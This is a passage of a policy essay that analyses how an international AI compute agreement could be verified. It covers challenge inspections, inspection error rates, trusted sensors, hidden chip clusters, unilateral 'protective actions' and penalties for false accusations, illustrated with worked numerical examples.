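| Deadline for access | 24 hours after the Council calls the inspection | 108 hours after inspectors reach the country |
| Yearly limit | 20 in each country | None |
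| Protection of unrelated secrets | Inspectors report only what bears on the agreement | The host may cover equipment, switch off computers and offer a random sample of rooms |
| Abuse of the procedure | No rule | The council considers whether the accuser abused its right and should pay some of the costs |

The draft's shorter deadline suits chips, which are easy to move. The draft would also let officials watch the warehouse during those 24 hours and search vehicles that leave. But the veto makes the deadline of little use against the two countries that matter most. Scher's later paper suggests a better arrangement, in which an international judge approves the search. The host country would have agreed to the judge's appointment but would have no say in individual cases.

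Removing the veto may not be enough. The chemical weapons treaty gives no right of refusal, yet no state had requested a challenge inspection as of June 2026, according to Scher's paper. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites a week after a chemical attack in Douma, Syria, on 7 April 2018. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), a law journal article, argued that they should have requested an inspection instead.

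States probably hesitate to request a challenge inspection because it is a formal accusation, and a visit that finds nothing can discredit it even if the accused has cleaned up the site. The accused can also demand inspections of the accuser. Governments have gentler options, such as an ordinary visit arranged with the country concerned. The OPCW (2026), which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, described reaching undeclared items at a Syrian military base this way in January 2026, after postponing the visit in 2025 for lack of security. By then Syria had a new government, which had little reason to protect its predecessor's secrets.

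By contrast, the United States and the former Soviet states carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years of START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Those inspections were routine, so requesting one was not an accusation. An agreement on compute could copy this by giving each side a yearly quota of inspections that the other expects it to use. Routine visits would also hide informants. If Washington inspects 20 sites a year and picks 16 of them at random, Beijing can't easily tell which four it chose because of tips. The disadvantage is that most of the random visits would find nothing.

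If the draft keeps its veto, refusing an inspection would be some evidence of a violation. Suppose that 4 of 40 suspected sites hold hidden chips, that the guilty states refuse inspection at 3 of them, and that innocent states refuse at 4 of the other 36 because the buildings hold unrelated secrets. Three of the seven refusals, or 43%, would then hide a violation, compared with 10% of all the suspected sites. If innocent states refused half the time, only 3 of 21 refusals, or 14%, would hide one. Baker and colleagues suggest defining a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, which would force an innocent state with a secret building to either admit inspectors or violate the agreement.

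### What an inspection result is worth

The draft allows up to 20 inspections a year in each country, or 40 in the United States and China together. Suppose the two governments use all 40 and 10% of their accusations are true. Suppose also that inspectors find the chips at 80% of the sites that have them and wrongly report a violation at 5% of innocent sites.

Four of the 40 sites hold hidden chips. On average, inspectors find the chips at 3.2 of these sites and wrongly report violations at 1.8 of the 36 innocent ones. So 64% of their 5 positive findings are correct. They clear the other 35 sites, but about 2% of those (0.8 sites) still hold hidden chips.

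Over five years, inspectors would wrongly find nine violations and miss four real ones. Wrong findings can happen without incompetence or fraud. For example, two small companies that share a building might each own fewer than 16 chips but have too many between them. Under the draft, broken chips also count as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction, so they could mistake a warehouse of scrap for a hidden cluster.

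These results depend heavily on how often the accusations are true:

| Accusations that are true | Positive findings that are right | Cleared sites that still hold hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 64% | 2% |
| 30% | 87% | 8% |
| 50% | 94% | 17% |

When governments accuse carelessly, most findings of a violation are wrong, but a clean inspection is very reliable. Clean inspections are less reliable when governments accuse only on strong evidence. An accuser with an excellent source could reasonably keep believing it after inspectors find nothing, and the accused could not prove that the accuser was being stubborn or dishonest. An agreement should therefore say in advance how many clean inspections close a case.

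Inspectors could check each positive finding a second time. If the second check had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, it would confirm on average 2.56 of the 3.2 real violations and only 0.09 of the 1.8 false ones, so about 97% of confirmed findings would be right. But the share of cleared sites with hidden chips would rise from 2% to about 4%. Fewer confirmed findings would be right in practice, because a second team would often repeat the first team's mistake, such as counting scrap chips as a violation.

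### When the findings are ambiguous

Inspectors might also find an empty warehouse with far more cooling equipment than any warehouse needs. Baker and colleagues list possible responses in rising order of severity. The inspecting body could first ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious organisation or site more intensively, for example by interviewing more of its staff or checking more of its chips. It could then use methods that would normally be too intrusive, such as reading the developer's code. In extreme cases it could demand that the accused switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. Finally, it could impose part of a penalty, or the whole penalty with some probability.

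Partial penalties are meant for a state that commits many small violations without leaving conclusive proof of any. Suppose a proven violation brings a penalty of 20, and a state commits five violations, each of which leaves inspectors only 30% sure. If inspectors punish only when they are more than 50% sure, the state receives no penalty. If they set the penalty in proportion to their confidence, the state receives a penalty of 6 for each violation, or 30 in total.

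The same rule rewards an accuser for creating doubt. A government that raised the inspectors' suspicion of an innocent rival to 30% with a few planted invoices would impose a loss of 6 on that rival each time. A false accuser would have even more reason to seek a shutdown. At $2 an hour for each chip, switching off 100,000 chips for a month would waste about $144 million of computing, and the rival would lose a month of AI development. A rule could help by giving an accuser's own evidence less weight at each successive step, so that inspectors could order a shutdown only on evidence they had found themselves.

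### Reassurance without exposure

All these errors would be rarer if inspectors could see more, but states have reasons to limit what inspectors see. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2020) argues that this conflict is the main obstacle to limiting arms. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security.

Suppose an arms limit would benefit each of two rivals by 10, and neither will accept one without at least a 50% chance of catching the other cheating. If every 10 percentage points of that chance expose secrets worth 1 to the inspected state, it loses 5 from monitoring and the deal is worth making. If they expose secrets worth 3, it loses 15, and the rivals keep arming even though both would prefer a limit. A monitoring method that exposes fewer secrets can make the deal worthwhile even if it is no better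 at catching cheating. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this problem in Iraq after the Gulf War, in the arms competition between the world wars and in the Cold War.

The draft agreement makes exposure more dangerous. Its register would give each government the locations of the other's clusters, which a military planner would see as a list of targets. Scher and colleagues also want chips gathered into fewer sites, partly because those are easier to disable. The chips may also hold the weights of valuable models, military data or customers' records, any of which an inspector could steal.

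Baker and colleagues hope to ease the trade-off with measuring devices that both sides trust. Sensors beside the chips would record how much power they drew. The owner would declare what the chips had been doing, and the inspecting side would check whether the declared work accounted for that power. To test the declaration, the inspecting side could rerun randomly chosen parts of the work in a special cluster. It would supply and operate the cluster's computers, while the inspected state would control the building and everything that left it. In its strictest form, the system would report only whether the site had complied.

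Both sides would approve the design of the devices, and the inspected state would take apart a random sample to look for hidden functions. If 10 of 1,000 sensors were doctored, the state would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one by taking apart 100, and about a 97% chance by taking apart 300. Inspections like these might have exposed the antennas in UNSCOM's relay stations.

The devices would help with accusations about registered sites. An accuser could cite a reading that both governments have, without revealing an informant, and an innocent company could clear itself without handing over its customer list. But the method isn't ready, and Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". The measurements would also have a margin of error. If it were 5%, a site with 100,000 Blackwell chips could hide the work of 5,000, about twice the number that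 Unemployment Labs thinks DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro.

None of this applies to the warehouse in Inner Mongolia, because no government will install sensors in a cluster it hasn't admitted to owning. Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem in verifying research restrictions, and notes that checks on how chips are used work only on chips that inspectors know about. Monitoring registered chips can still make a hidden cluster less useful. If inspectors review the code of every large training run on registered chips, a secret project can't easily test its ideas in a small hidden cluster and then train the final model on a large registered one.

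The supply of hidden chips should also shrink. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, but chips usually last only a few years. If inspectors track every new chip from the factory, the old ones will matter less each year. Accusations about secret sites would therefore be hardest to judge in the agreement's first years, when the two governments would also trust each other least.

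The trade-off is milder at a secret site in one respect, because inspectors only need to know whether the building contains a large cluster. They can usually tell by walking through it, without looking at code or models. Still, if the building is a missile factory, its owner won't want foreigners inside.

### The finding and the response

If the inspectors do get in and count 2,000 chips, the Council decides under Article XI whether this is a violation. It can then order extra monitoring, make China give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action. But the Council works by consensus, so China could block the finding.

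The accuser may also decide not to press the matter. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. American silence over Pakistan gives this some support, although Washington delayed a strategic arms treaty over the Krasnoyarsk radar.

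Governments could reduce both problems by having inspectors establish the facts and the Council decide only how to respond. If inspectors counted 2,000 unregistered chips, they would report this to every member, and no government could veto the report. The nuclear agency already works partly this way. It checks compliance itself and leaves enforcement mostly to governments and the Security Council.

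Article XII of the draft lets a single member take "Protective Actions" without going to the Council first if there is "credible evidence" that anyone is developing superintelligence in breach of the agreement. These actions include sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes, and the other members promise not to retaliate. The member must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, but it doesn't have to publish its evidence. The Council reviews the action afterwards, and a member with a seat on the Council could block any criticism of its own action.

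A false accusation could do the most harm under this part of the draft, because a government could bomb a rival's data centers on evidence nobody else had examined. Scher and colleagues recognise the danger. They describe force as a last resort, forbid its use as a pretext for conquest or regime change, and hope the deadlines are short enough for governments to wait for a ruling. However, a government may decide for itself that the matter is too urgent to wait.

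A stricter rule would allow force only after the accused had refused an inspection or inspectors had confirmed the violation. An inspection under the draft takes about a day to begin, so few emergencies would be too urgent to wait for one. The United States and China would first have to give up their vetoes. Otherwise, the accused could block the inspection and the accuser would treat the refusal as permission to attack.

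### Penalties for false accusations

Fining any government whose accusation fails is a simple way to discourage false accusations, but it can deter honest governments more than dishonest ones.

A fine for unconfirmed accusations can deter an honest government without deterring a dishonest one. Suppose an honest government thinks there is a 30% chance that a site holds hidden chips, and inspectors find hidden chips 80% of the time. Its accusation then has a 24% chance of being confirmed. If success is worth 10 and failure brings a fine of 4, its expected gain of 2.4 is less than its expected loss of about 3, so it stays silent. A dishonest government that knows the site is empty gains 6 from the headlines and disruption whatever the inspectors find, so it is still ahead by 2 after paying the fine. A fine of 7 would deter the dishonest government, but it would also deter every honest government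 that was less than about 51% sure.

It would be better to punish only accusations made in bad faith, and to punish them heavily. Suppose the fine is 40, and investigators prove bad faith in 20% of the cases where it exists but wrongly find it in 1% of honest cases. A lying government then expects to lose 8, more than the 6 it gains, while an honest one expects to lose only 0.4.

It is hard to prove what an accuser believed. American officials passed on the Niger letters although they had doubts about them, but many analysts sincerely believed Curveball. As a partial solution, the accuser could record its evidence before the inspection without revealing it, by publishing a digital fingerprint of its file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If inspectors found nothing, the accuser could show the file to an agreed examiner, who would check that it matched the fingerprint and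 supported the charge. The accuser could still refuse to show a file that would expose an informant, so a refusal would have to count against it without being treated as proof of bad faith.

The agreement would also need someone impartial to decide on accusations. The draft's Council could not do so impartially when the accuser was one of its members. The chemical weapons treaty bars both the accuser and the accused from voting when its council decides whether to stop an inspection.

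A yearly limit on inspections discourages frivolous requests without anyone having to judge motives. A government that uses one of its 20 inspections on a site it knows to be empty has one fewer for a site it suspects. The limit works only on governments that want to find something, since a government that only wants headlines doesn't need an inspection.

Individuals need gentler treatment than governments. The draft protects whistleblowers who give credible information in good faith. This excludes liars, but an employee who is honestly mistaken may also worry about not qualifying. Scher and colleagues left rewards out of the text because some governments might see them as payment for betrayal, whereas Scher's later paper favours them. An agreement that pays for information should do so only after inspectors confirm it, and should not punish honest mistakes. The employee at the warehouse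 would already be risking prison, and even a small chance of a further penalty from the inspecting body might keep them quiet.
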